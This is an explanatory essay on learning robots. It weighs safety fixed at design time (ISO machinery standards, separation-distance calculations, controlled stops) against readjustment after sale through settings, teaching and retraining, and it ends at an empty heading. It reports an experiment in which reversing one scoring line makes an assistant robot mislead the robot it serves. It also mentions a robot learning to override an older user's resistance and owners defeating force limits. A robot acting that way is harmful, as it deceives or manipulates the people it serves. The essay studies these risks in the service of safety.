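# Learning robots: how much safety to fix at design time and how much to leave open to change after deployment

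## Learning robots and the two times at which safety can be set

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response to them. Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues' *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* uses the 2012 definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which describes a robot as a powered mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, that moves within its environment to perform intended tasks with a degree of autonomy. Autonomy here means only that the machine can do its task based on its current state and sensor readings, without a person stepping in. The definition excludes voice assistants, because they have no body, and 3D printers, because they follow their instructions regardless of what happens around them.

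A robot can meet that definition and still run a fixed program. Engineers write a rule that links sensor readings to movements, such as stopping if something comes closer than 30 centimetres, and the robot follows that same rule throughout its working life. A *learning robot* is one whose behaviour depends at least partly on data and can change with further training. In its guidance on machine learning in machinery, ISO (2021) distinguishes two stages: training, in which the control system learns its expected behaviour, and inference, in which it operates autonomously. A maker can finish training before sale and freeze the result, or training can continue or restart once the robot is in someone's home.

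Safety can therefore come from work done before a robot is sold or after it enters use. A *design-time safety measure* is a limit, mechanism or rule that the maker puts in place and tests before selling the robot. A *post-deployment change* is any change in the robot's behaviour after it enters use. Design-time measures miss whatever the designers failed to foresee, while post-deployment changes can undo what the maker tested. People who work on robot safety disagree about how much to rely on each.

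The disagreement mattered less while fixed programs were the norm. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, describes the old routine of writing a program, locking the machine in a metal cage and letting it repeat its task. Industrial safety standards were based on the premise that anyone who can map a robotic arm's path can bound its risk. Barez writes that the systems now moving into hospitals and homes run on *foundation models*, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, including controlling robots. One way to adapt them is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. A robot of this kind, if told to clean up a spill in the kitchen, uses the model to interpret that particular room, infer what the speaker wants and generate a plan on the spot, rather than matching the room against a list.

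Learning robots have probably begun to move into hospitals and homes, but not gone far. Barez says such systems are moving there today, yet he assigns work in recovery wards and help for older people to the next generation of machines. His opening example is a humanoid that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. It ran on a pre-mapped track, in its own lane, with a support crew behind it. He and his colleagues have also run experiments on a commercial robot dog controlled by a foundation model.

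The running example is an imaginary home robot for an older woman who lives alone. It has a wheeled base and two arms, and it hands her objects (a glass of water, a pill box, scissors) and steadies her as she stands up from a chair. These jobs place conflicting demands on the arms. A weak arm can safely hand over a glass because the task takes little force, but steadying her takes a firm arm, because one that gives way when she leans on it is worse than none. Her needs will also change. After a hip operation she may want support on the other side, more slowly, or at a different height, and the maker cannot know which when it sells the robot.

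### The order in which machine engineers reduce risk

Machine-safety engineering already has a rule about when to address safety, and it gives priority to the design stage. The rule is in ISO 12100, the basic standard for all machinery, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010). A draft revision that ISO (2025) circulated keeps that priority and adds passages on artificial intelligence and remote software updates. The German standards body lists a draft dated July 2026, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), which was open for public comment until 14 September. The new passages therefore indicate the direction engineers are taking but do not yet bind anyone who follows the standard.

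The designer first determines the machine's limits, including its intended use and any misuse that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The designer then identifies the hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and estimates the risk of each as a combination of the harm's probability and severity. If a risk is too high, the designer takes measures to reduce it in three steps.

Inherently safe design comes first. The designer removes the hazard or reduces the risk by changing the machine itself rather than adding guards. ISO's examples apply directly to robots: limiting the force of a moving part, limiting its mass or speed and hence its kinetic energy, or widening the gap between two parts until a finger can enter it safely. On the home robot, this means light arms, rounded edges and motors too weak to crush a hand. This works well for the glass of water, but it cannot remove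 the hazard from holding a woman up, because the force that supports her can also bruise her or pull her over.

Designers address the remaining hazards through safeguarding, which uses physical guards and protective devices such as light curtains or pressure-sensitive edges, with emergency stops as a complement. On the home robot, a contact sensor could halt the arm when it meets something unexpected, but halting while the woman is halfway out of her chair could create a new hazard. According to ISO, an emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating further hazards. Where that is impossible, the designer should question whether a stop function is the best solution.

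The last step is to address the remaining risk with information for use, which includes instructions, warnings, and advice on training and protective equipment. For the home robot, this is a handbook that explains where to put one's feet. ISO does not allow such information to replace either of the earlier steps.

This order has practical reasons. A hazard can be eliminated outright only at the design stage. Features inherent in the machine are likely to keep working, but experience has shown that even good safeguards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. Measures that users take, such as training and supervision, rank below all of these. ISO holds that measures at the design stage are preferable and usually more effective, and the same edition assumes that a hazard without any protective measure will sooner or later lead to harm.

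This is a strong case for acting early, but it assumes that the designer can work out what the machine will do. For a metal press, the list of dangerous movements is short. For a robot that generates its own plans, the designer can still list the positions, speeds and forces the arm is capable of, but not when the robot will use them. This affects the three steps unequally, because a weak motor stays weak whatever the robot learns, while a handbook warning about how the robot behaves may become false within months.

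### Five routes by which behaviour changes after sale

"Changing the robot" can mean at least five different activities, and arguments about it go wrong when people mean different ones.

| Route | On the home robot | Who acts | Who tests the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | A carer slows the arm or raises the height at which it offers a glass | User or operator | The maker can test the permitted range before sale; usually nobody tests the chosen value |
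| Teaching by a user | A daughter guides the arm to show where her mother wants support | User | Often only the teacher, by trying it out |
| Learning on the robot | The control system adjusts its grip after each hand-over | No person at that moment; the maker chose the learning method | Nobody, unless the maker built in an automatic check |
| Retraining by the maker | An update arrives overnight with a newly fine-tuned model | Maker | The maker, before release |
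| Alteration by an owner or third party | A repairer fits stronger motors or loads other software | Owner, repairer or another firm | Whoever makes the alteration, if anyone |

*Reprogramming* is a change that a person makes on purpose after deployment, which includes every row except learning on the robot. A *modifier* is anyone who changes a robot after sale, including the maker when it sends an update.

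Settings allow the most limited kind of change because the maker defines the options in advance. Where different modes of operation need different protective measures, ISO asks for a selector that locks in each position, or an equivalent such as access codes that reserve certain functions for certain operators. A carer might then be able to change the arm's speed, while the woman herself or a visiting grandchild could not.

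Industrial workers have long taught robot arms by leading them through a movement. ISO lists teaching among the tasks that a designer must examine for hazards. If the teacher has to work with a guard open or a protective device disabled, the machine needs a special mode that turns off all other modes, allows movement only while the teacher holds down a control, and reduces speed, power or force. These are sensible rules for protecting the teacher, but they do not cover what the robot later does with what it was taught. In a factory, a safety engineer may check the result before production starts, but the daughter in the living room has no safety engineer to do this.

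When a robot learns on board, its behaviour can change without anyone noticing. ISO's draft classes "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence as a malfunction, alongside failed components and power supply disturbances. Its example is a system whose rate of false positives or false negatives drifts past an acceptable limit. The word "unintended" doesn't settle which changes count, because a maker who sells a robot that adapts to its owner intends its behaviour to evolve, and only some of the changes will be unwelcome. ISO's earlier guidance, *Safety of machinery* (2021), addresses machine learning designed to act within specific limits. That points towards *fixed limits*, which are bounds on speed, force, distance or permitted actions that later learning and ordinary users cannot alter. One way to enforce them is a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed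 action against those bounds before the robot moves.

Retraining by the maker is the route with the clearest duty to test, at least on paper. Under the draft, somebody must validate any remote update that can affect safety, and nobody may change safety-related parameters remotely without confirming that the update is acceptable and creates no hazardous situation. Losing the connection partway through an update must not cause danger. The people affected must hear about the update beforehand, and the maker must revise the instructions to match. ISO's example of a bad update is one that changes the expected state of an interlock from locked to unlocked. An interlock is a device that keeps a machine from running while a guard is open. An engineer can find that error by reading the configuration. Errors in a fine-tuned model are harder to find because the training may have changed a very large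 number of internal values, none of them labelled "unlocked" or anything similar, so the maker has to test how the robot behaves. The draft doesn't specify how many trials, or what kind, would be enough to validate a learned behaviour.

Changes made by an owner or a third party are the furthest from the maker's control. Under a note in the draft, the "designer" of a machine can include the user in the case of safety-relevant modifications. On that reading, a repairer who fits stronger motors takes on the designer's task, including risk assessment. (The legal tests for when a change counts as a new product do not simply follow the standard.) It seems doubtful that many owners would know this, and they may have good reasons to go ahead anyway. ISO warns that people have an incentive to bypass a protective measure when it slows the work or prevents a task. If the maker sets the home robot's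 force limit too low to hold the woman's weight, her family has a strong reason to look for someone who can raise it.

The routes also mix when a maker fine-tunes its next model on what users have taught a thousand robots. A lesson given in one kitchen can then change how a robot arm behaves in another, where nobody gave or asked for that lesson.

### An early discussion: Utrecht, February 2014

Some people who build care robots were worried about robots changing in use well before foundation models arrived. On 16 and 17 February 2014, the research project Epinet brought roboticists, ethicists and lawyers to Utrecht to discuss robot autonomy in care and companionship. Rommetveit, Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues, in *Making robotic autonomy through science, ethics and law?*, paraphrase the discussion from written notes and do not name the speakers. Because the group was small and invited, the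 report is good evidence of what practitioners were asking at the time, but not of how many of them agreed.

One roboticist, who worked with therapeutic robots for children with autism and older people with dementia, argued that patients have to like the robot, so it must be adaptable. But the human, the robot or both may then adapt, with uncertain results. He considered adaptiveness a key issue with the highest ethical stakes. His examples concerned morals and belief more than physical injury. In the film *Robot & Frank*, an owner turns his robot into a thief, and workshop participants also discussed whether a robot could convert to a religion because of what people had taught it. It is reasonable to extend his worry to a badly timed arm movement, but this goes beyond his own argument.

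Other participants had more limited kinds of adaptation in mind. A roboticist who worked with children recovering from brain disease and injury described a robot that stays active or calm according to the child's needs. It responds to data about the child in pre-defined ways, so it is closer to choosing settings automatically than to open-ended learning. Another speaker wanted "controlled autonomy", in which humans remain in command and the robot can at least detect that it is in trouble and call for help. He found it hard to imagine applications in which people would want to give up all control. In a separate discussion of technical problems, he said that safety problems emerge in unpredictable environments, and that any human environment is by definition unpredictable.

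When someone suggested encoding ethics into robots, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, one of the Epinet researchers asked who should encode the norms and how they would apply in parts of society with very different customs. The question is a practical one because any of the parties that the table above lists as able to modify a robot could be given that role. A lawyer at the workshop named much the same group as the parties behind a robot's conduct: modellers, producers, programmers, owners, users and teachers. An ethicist thought it was still too early to state definitively what the principles should be, and wanted research and development to shape them from the bottom up and standards to put them into practice.

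The final round of discussion covered funding, jobs, public expectations and the place of ethicists in companies. Nobody weighed design-time safety against later readjustment or proposed testbeds, but two suggestions were related to the subject. One roboticist said it was time to require specific ethical approval for robots, as for clinical trials and experiments on human subjects. The roboticist who had worried about adaptiveness called for "guardians of robots", people who would oversee problems in care and connect responsibilities to situations. Such approval would normally come before a robot is used with patients, while a guardian would oversee its use. The participants did not connect the two proposals or ask what a guardian should do when a robot no longer behaves as it did when it was approved.

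## The case for fixing safety before a robot is sold

The Utrecht workshop left open what a guardian should do when a robot no longer behaves as it did when someone approved it. One answer is to prevent that change. The maker trains the robot, tests it and freezes everything its safety depends on before selling it. Owners can still choose among settings the maker has tested. Anyone who teaches, retrains or rebuilds the robot in a way that affects safety has to repeat the same tests on it.

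### Why the mistakes should come before the sale

A maker can reverse a bad software update within hours, but an older woman who breaks a hip may never walk as well again. Trial and error is a poor way for a robot to learn once its errors can injure other people, and rare faults are hard to notice in time. Suppose that one in 10,000 hand-overs of an object from robot to person causes an injury. Someone who teaches a robot a new hand-over and tries it 20 times has about one chance in 500 of seeing the fault, while 1,000 robots that each make ten hand-overs a day will injure one person a day on average. A maker with a test rig and a dummy hand can run 30,000 hand-overs before selling anything. If none of them fails, the maker can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below one in 10,000, as long as the trials resemble real use in kitchens.

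An owner who lets her robot keep learning has made a choice, but bystanders such as a visiting grandchild or a plumber have not. Factories deal with this problem by controlling who comes in. ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot cells, assumes that the workplace excludes the public or restricts its access, and that the people near the robot are working adults (ISO, 2025). Homes have no such controls. The grandchild has not agreed to a robot with fixed behaviour either, but somebody has measured that robot's risk and judged it acceptable, whereas nobody knows the risk from next month's version of a robot that learns. So the argument from consent is an argument for a known and bounded risk, which a robot that changes could in principle also offer.

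Safety tests provide evidence only about the system as it was when tested. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems*, point out that current verification methods typically assume that a system will never change its behaviour. A learning system changes by definition, so learning is likely to invalidate the verification. They gave this as one of two reasons why safety-critical systems at the time contained no AI; the other was that nobody could trace how a neural network reached a decision. A robot that has changed may be as safe as before, or safer, but the earlier verification no longer guarantees it. Winfield and Jirotka allow that researchers may yet solve this problem. Until they do, a buyer has no good way to tell a harmless change from a dangerous one.

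People also make mistakes with machines that they are free to adjust. A tired carer may pick the wrong mode, or a technician may enter a value meant for another model. ISO's order of measures ranks anything that relies on users' conduct last. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, and finds that the new one requires protection of safety parameters against unauthorised change. It also requires a checksum, a short number computed from the settings that no longer matches if anyone alters one of them. Designers make mistakes too, and a designer's error is repeated in every robot the company sells. But a designer's work, unlike a carer's choice of mode, goes through risk assessment and testing before it reaches anybody.

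The argument about assurance matters most. If a particular kind of learning after sale were shown to preserve the safety that was tested, concerns about irreversible harm and missing consent would apply to it no more than to the original sale. The strength of the case for fixing everything in advance therefore depends on whether retraining erodes built-in safety, which is an empirical question.

### The protective separation distance

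A fixed safety measure can be a simple distance. When a robot arm and a person share a space without a fence, one accepted method is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how far away the person is and the robot must stop before the two can meet. The shortest distance that still leaves time to stop is the *protective separation distance*. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, set out the method. ISO has moved most of that specification's requirements into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which devotes a binding annex, Annex L, to the separation distance.

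Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the specification's formula as a sum of six terms:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 0.5 metres per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

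| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Ss | How far the robot travels while braking | 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.075 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor registers it | Depends on the sensor |
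| Zd | Uncertainty about where the person is | Depends on the sensor |
| Zr | Uncertainty about where the robot is | Usually tiny |

The first three terms add up to 0.765 metres. The division by two assumes that the robot brakes steadily, so that its average speed while braking is half its starting speed. An engineer who cannot assume this would count the full speed for the full 0.3 seconds and get 0.84 metres. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives the uncertainty in the robot's own position as typically 0.1 millimetres, which is small enough to ignore. The reach term C matters more. For light curtains, a related standard sets it at eight times the amount by which the smallest detectable object exceeds 14 millimetres, as Ding, Cui and colleagues explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). If the smallest object a curtain can detect is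 30 millimetres thick, C adds 128 millimetres and raises the total from 0.765 to about 0.89 metres.

The person's walking accounts for most of the distance. Halving the robot's speed shortens it by only about 6 centimetres if the stopping time stays the same, while halving the stopping time shortens it by 28. According to Bricher and Müller, where sensors cannot measure how fast someone is moving, the specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second at distances above half a metre and 2.0 below that. This assumption lets a designer fix the distance without observing the person, although a child who runs at the robot will exceed the assumed speed.

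In practice a robot usually slows down before it stops for a person. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at normal speed when both fields are clear, slows in proportion as someone crosses the outer field, and stops when they enter the inner one. If the inner field ends at 0.9 metres and the outer one at 1.9, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.4 metres away.

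This calculation is attractive because it does not depend on what the robot has learned, but it does depend on the robot's hardware staying the same. If a technician fits a heavier gripper and the stopping time grows from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the first three terms come to 1.135 metres. A robot that still uses the old figure will let people come 37 centimetres too close, and its ordinary behaviour will not reveal the error.

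The rule is also of little use for the older woman and her home robot. ISO 10218-2 does not apply to household products, health care or lifting people, and a robot cannot hand her a glass from 0.77 metres beyond her reach. When a task requires contact, designers have to limit the force of the contact instead.

### A helpful robot and one changed line of code

A robot that plans its own actions may have to weigh what is good for a person as well as how to avoid hitting her, and its designers must then decide who can change the weighting. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed that it takes little to make such a robot act against the person it serves. They used two Nao robots, 60-centimetre humanoids, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong. A red robot played the human and a blue robot played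 the assistant, and only the blue robot had the information about which button was correct.

About once a second, the assistant compared five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It worked out where the red robot was heading and simulated how each option would end, assuming that the red robot would follow any pointing. A robot's score for each ending depended on its final distance from the wrong button, from about 0.08 for standing on it to almost 1 for being well away from it. If the best and worst options differed in value by more than 0.2, the assistant carried out the best one.

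The experimenters changed only the line of code that turned the scores into that value. In the helpful version, the value was the red robot's score. When the red robot headed for the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the correct one; otherwise it did not interfere. In the competitive version, the value was the assistant's own score, so it walked to the correct button whatever the red robot did. In the aggressive version, the value was the red robot's score with a minus sign in front. The assistant pointed to the wrong button when the red robot was heading for the correct one, and did nothing when the red robot was already heading for the wrong one.

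This was a demonstration with a few runs of each version, and the outcome follows almost directly from the code. The red robot obeyed because it was programmed to, while a person might have stopped trusting the assistant after one bad tip. Still, any robot that helps by looking ahead must predict what will happen to someone and score that outcome, and a harmful robot can use the same prediction and scoring methods unchanged.

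Winfield's Robohub article *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) presents the conclusions of the later conference paper, which describe three risks. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits naive or vulnerable users. No technical measure would prevent this, though the fear of exposure might. A user or support engineer could also choose settings, by mistake or on purpose, that take the robot outside an "ethical envelope". Vanderelst and Winfield consider malicious hacking the most serious risk. It remains possible even when the ethics are hard-coded, and they doubt that technical protection would deter the most determined attackers.

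They would remove the risk from adjustable settings by having the maker hard-code the robot's ethics, so that neither users nor support engineers can change them. This part of their argument clearly favours fixing safety before sale. Hard-coding does not protect against a dishonest manufacturer, who does the damage before the sale, and it would stop the owner from correcting that damage.

It is also hard to tell which settings are ethical. The speed of the home robot's arm seems to be a matter of comfort, while whether the robot tells the daughter about a missed pill is a matter of privacy. How often it repeats a reminder lies somewhere in between. The phrase "ethical envelope" suggests a range within which a user could safely choose, but the remedy leaves no range, so the woman loses the chance to set the robot according to her own wishes about privacy, which the maker has never heard.

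The 2016 paper still advocated ethical robots, but by 2018 Winfield himself had serious doubts about embedding ethical decision-making in real safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) writes that no ethical robots exist in the real world and that none seem likely for some years. In the same post he uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between machines that reason about ethics and machines whose design simply prevents harm, such as the blunt plastic knife that comes with airline food. Winfield and Jirotka want every robot to be at least as harmless by design as the knife. The home robot's light arms and rounded edges provide this kind of safety, and they don't depend on a score whose sign someone could reverse.

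### What cautious limits cost

Limits set for the worst case also slow a robot down the rest of the time. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) attribute unnecessary halts in separation monitoring to conservative assumptions, such as a person who always walks at the same speed. Bricher and Müller report that installers often limit a robot's speed across the whole workspace to the lowest that any spot in it requires. They tested a camera system that adjusts the speed to the distance of the person, and in some versions of each body part. In a single screwing task with few participants, the robot arm finished in up to 15 per cent less time than with conventional safety equipment. They state that the system is not certified or ready for use.

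A factory can calculate what 15 per cent more time costs and decide to pay it. But extra time doesn't help a home robot if the limit leaves its arm too weak to steady the woman. The limit protects her from the robot, but not from falling if she then gets up alone.

Defenders of fixed limits can answer that much of this loss comes from ignorance, which better engineering can reduce without loosening the rule. Parma and colleagues add the person's acceleration to the calculation and predict the smallest distance between person and robot during a worst-case stop. With the better of their two methods, the robot strayed 63 per cent less from its planned path than with the other, while still complying with the standard's guidelines. *Data-Driven Configuration* instead records where people stand in a cell over time, proposes new zones, and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and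 floor space. An engineer can do this and still fix safety in advance, provided that somebody validates the new zones before the robot uses them. But an engineer who does so concedes that the original zones rested on a guess about where people would stand.

A blunter answer is that some robots should not be sold for some tasks. A maker who cannot build an arm that safely supports a woman as she stands can sell a robot that fetches glasses, and leave the support to a carer or a grab rail. This does her little harm if a carer is in the next room, but it may do her a good deal of harm if she lives alone and nobody comes until evening. People who want safety fixed before sale tend to count the injuries that a robot causes, while their critics also count the injuries it could have prevented.

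### When stopping causes the injury

Many fixed safety measures amount to stopping the machine when in doubt. This works for a press or a fenced robot arm, because a machine without power comes to rest and stays there. Ding and colleagues at Siemens explain why it fails for a robot that walks on two legs. If someone cuts the power, the robot falls. To be safe, it has to stay switched on and keep balancing, so its safe state depends on the same control software whose failure the engineers are trying to guard against. Stopping too abruptly can also topple it. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still.

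Researchers built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, which carried small cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain across the open side detected anyone who entered, and a safety controller then sent the robot a stop command by radio. Engineers can assess everything up to that command with established methods. The robot itself took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, and the whole process, from detection to stop, took about 1.1 seconds at worst. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the short side of the cell.

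Ding and colleagues also cut the humanoid's radio link in four different ways, three times each, and every time it came to a balanced stand within 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but twelve trials provide very little evidence about rare failures. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, the pair of switches that cuts the power has a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid's controlled halt can't yet be certified because nobody has established such a rate for it.

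There is also no finished safety standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO is writing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots of this kind, on legs or wheels. When the work was proposed, BSI, the British standards body, noted that existing standards for industrial robots, driverless trucks and personal care robots do not cover balancing robots in industry. In June 2026 ISO listed the standard as a committee draft under consultation, which is not binding. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so the standard would be finished around mid-2028. DIN lists a European version that began in January 2026. The draft leaves out robots that people ride or wear, and it covers only workplaces that exclude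 or restrict the public, so even the finished standard will not specify how a home robot should stop.

The home robot may stay upright without power, but stopping it can still endanger the woman leaning on it. If she is halfway out of her chair, cutting the power may let her drop, and freezing the arm may leave her hanging on to it at a height where she can neither stand nor sit. Hesitation can do harm too. In one experiment in his 2025 post, Winfield gave a small robot the job of keeping two others, which stood in for people, out of a danger zone. Every half second the robot reconsidered which one to head for, and on many runs it kept switching between them. On one run both went in, although it could easily have reached one of them.

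The safe response that a maker fixes before sale can be something other than a stop. The maker can define a controlled ending for each task, such as continuing to support the woman, lowering her slowly back into the chair and only then letting go, and can test it with weighted dummies before selling the robot. This seems better than leaving her family to find out what works. But it loses much of the simplicity that made fixed measures attractive. Cutting the power requires no information about the situation, whereas a controlled ending needs working motors and sensors, and software that recognises that the arm is holding a person and that the chair is still behind her.

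If part of that software is learned, someone who retrains the control of balance or grip may also change how long the robot takes to stop. Every separation distance that the maker calculated from the old stopping time would then be wrong.

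## The case for readjusting behaviour during use

A maker has to guess how people will use a robot, however carefully it works out stopping times and controlled endings. People who favour readjustment agree that a maker should test a robot before selling it, but they deny that those tests can settle how the robot should behave for the rest of its working life. They think the maker should sell a robot that is safe enough to start with, watch how it does, and keep correcting it with help from the people who live or work beside it. They have several arguments for this, which support different kinds of change.

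### Places nobody can describe in advance

If 20 features of a kitchen affect how a robot should hand over a glass, and each has two states, such as a wet or dry floor or a lamp that is on or off, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. Testing each one for a minute, day and night, would take about two years, and real kitchens differ in far more than 20 ways.

At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six roboticists debated how to deal with such variety, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Daniela Rus of MIT argued that physics provides clean models for controlled settings, but that their assumptions fail elsewhere, so robots have to adapt from experience. Her colleague Leslie Kaelbling replied that data reveal patterns without explaining them, and that a robot built without models may work for a while and then suddenly fail. Aude Billard of EPFL, a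 Swiss university, added that real-world data are scarce while the variety of tasks is endless.

Rus makes a good case for training robots on data, but a weaker one for training them after sale. Her group collects data in a test kitchen, where volunteers wear sensors as they chop vegetables and pour liquids. A maker could collect data like this for years, train the robot and then stop it from learning before sale. But the maker can't collect information about a particular home beforehand, such as which hip the older woman will have operated on. This argument for learning after sale also applies less to fixed limits than to learned skills. A separation distance works in a kitchen that nobody has described, but a skill such as steadying someone may not.

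### Collingridge's dilemma and changing values

Some effects of a robot take years to appear. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they do, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem.

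After two years, for instance, women who lean on a robot might be found to walk less and lose strength in their legs. A test with a weighted dummy would not reveal this. The maker could send out an overnight update that reduces the arm's support slightly each month, which is far cheaper than recalling a thousand machines. But if the local authority has meanwhile cut carers' visits because the robot seemed to work well enough, the update will not restore them.

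Collingridge's advice favours robots that people can easily restore to an earlier state, which learning can make difficult. An arm that has adjusted its grip after every hand-over for two years, with no saved copy of its earlier state, is harder to correct than one that never learned. So his dilemma supports changes that somebody records and can undo, but counts against untracked learning.

What people want from a robot can also change. In *Design for value change* (2018), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes several ways this happens. A new value can emerge, an old one can become more or less important, or people can come to understand a value differently and draw different requirements from it. The woman may buy the robot because she fears falling, but mind its cameras much more a year later, once her balance has recovered.

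A designer can respond to this without making the robot learn. Van de Poel's options include products that people can alter later and products that serve different values without alteration, such as a camera with a sliding cover. Another difficulty arises when the robot itself has changed what its owner wants. Someone who has lived under a camera for a year may stop objecting because she has thought about it or because she has given up. A maker who takes her silence as a new preference and relaxes the privacy settings could be wrong about her, and no data from the robot would show it.

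### The claim to decide at home

A robot arm that holds a woman while she stands up is more like a carer's hands than a refrigerator. If a human carer pulls too fast, she can tell him to slow down, and it would be absurd to make her write to his employer first. I don't think the maker should control the arm's speed, even if it would choose a better one, because it is her body and her home.

*Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (Santoni de Sio, 2016), a white paper for the Dutch road authority, similarly assumes that nobody may force a driver to hand over control to an automated system, because that would violate her freedom, although the system may nudge her to do so.

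Robots that adapt by themselves do not necessarily respect this claim. *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), a Nautilus interview with the robotics researcher Sharmita Dey of ETH Zurich, opens with the example of Paro, a robot seal for people with dementia. Paro now uses scripted responses. A future version might learn that Sally, who is 96, resists reminders unless they follow a favourite song. Playing the song first could be considerate, but the robot would also have learned how to overcome Sally's resistance without her having decided anything.

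*End-user programming* leaves more of the decision with the person. People who are not programmers specify what a robot does by putting together the steps of a task or by demonstrating it. *A Meta-Design Approach to Collaborative Robotics to Achieve Sustainability Goals*, a 2025 position paper by Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni, describes PRAISE, a system for pharmacists who prepare medicines to individual order. A pharmacist describes a preparation in a chat window, and a language model turns the description into a robot task. Because such models tend to overlook details in requests, PRAISE also displays the task as a diagram that the pharmacist can check and change. To show the robot where a container stands, the pharmacist can guide the robot to it and record the position, or take a photo with the robot's camera. Experienced users can share with beginners what they have defined.

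Gargioni and colleagues show that engineers can build such a tool, but they give no test results to show that pharmacists make fewer mistakes with it. A pharmacist is also professionally trained to spot a wrong dose, while the woman's daughter has no comparable training in judging how hard an arm may pull.

A person's claim to decide what happens in her own home also has limits. It covers how fast the robot helps the woman up, but not how fast its arm swings past a visiting plumber. And it counts against some kinds of readjustment. If she is used to the arm's timing and an overnight update changes it, the maker has overridden her just as much as if it had locked the setting. People who rely on this argument should therefore want her to be able to refuse an update, though that would make it harder for the maker to remove a dangerous fault from every robot it has sold.

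### From a correction to a new version

Readjusting a learned skill usually takes four steps. A person corrects the robot or demonstrates the task, the robot or its maker stores the data, the maker retrains the model, and the new version goes to one robot or many. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence carried out the first three steps with a foundation model that controls a pair of robot arms.

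The robot repeatedly attempts a task, such as folding a shirt, while an expert operator watches some of the attempts. If the robot is about to make a serious mistake, the operator takes over by remote control and shows it how to recover. The system stores camera images, arm positions and movements, including from failed attempts, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.

The engineers then train a second model to estimate, at any moment, how many steps remain until the task is done. Every step costs one point and a failed attempt costs a large number of points, so the value of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps still to go. The *advantage* of a stretch of movement measures how much better things went than this model expected:

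advantage = points during the stretch + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the model predicts 100 more steps, and after the robot takes 10, it predicts 80 more. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, because the predicted number of remaining steps fell by 20 in only 10 steps. If the robot had dropped a sleeve during those 10 steps and the model still predicted 100 more, the advantage would be −10.

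Finally, the engineers retrain the robot's main model on all the stored attempts, good and bad. Each movement carries a label, positive if its advantage exceeded a threshold and negative if not, so the model learns what both kinds look like. During use, the engineers give the model the positive label, and it produces movements of the better kind.

Amin and colleagues tested this on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes:

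| Task | Data from the robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without human corrections | About 50 per cent more items folded per hour |
| Cardboard boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with an operator stepping in | Twice as many boxes per hour after the second round |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections | 97 per cent success from a starting position that often defeated the earlier version |

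On the espresso task and a more varied laundry task, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours.

These are large gains, and they came from practice on real machines. But the company tested its own product, with its own expert operators, on tasks where a failure means a badly folded shirt or spilled coffee. Boxes per hour fell after the first round and rose after the second, so a customer given the intermediate version would have had a slower robot. The scoring also rewards speed. That suits a box factory, but a home robot trained this way would learn to get the woman out of her chair faster, unless the people labelling the attempts counted a hurried lift as a failure.

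The maker must then choose which robots get the new version. A version for one robot can fit its household closely, but only that household will find its faults. A fleet-wide release produces evidence much faster but puts everyone at risk from the same mistake. Makers can compromise by releasing a version in stages and halting if something goes wrong.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

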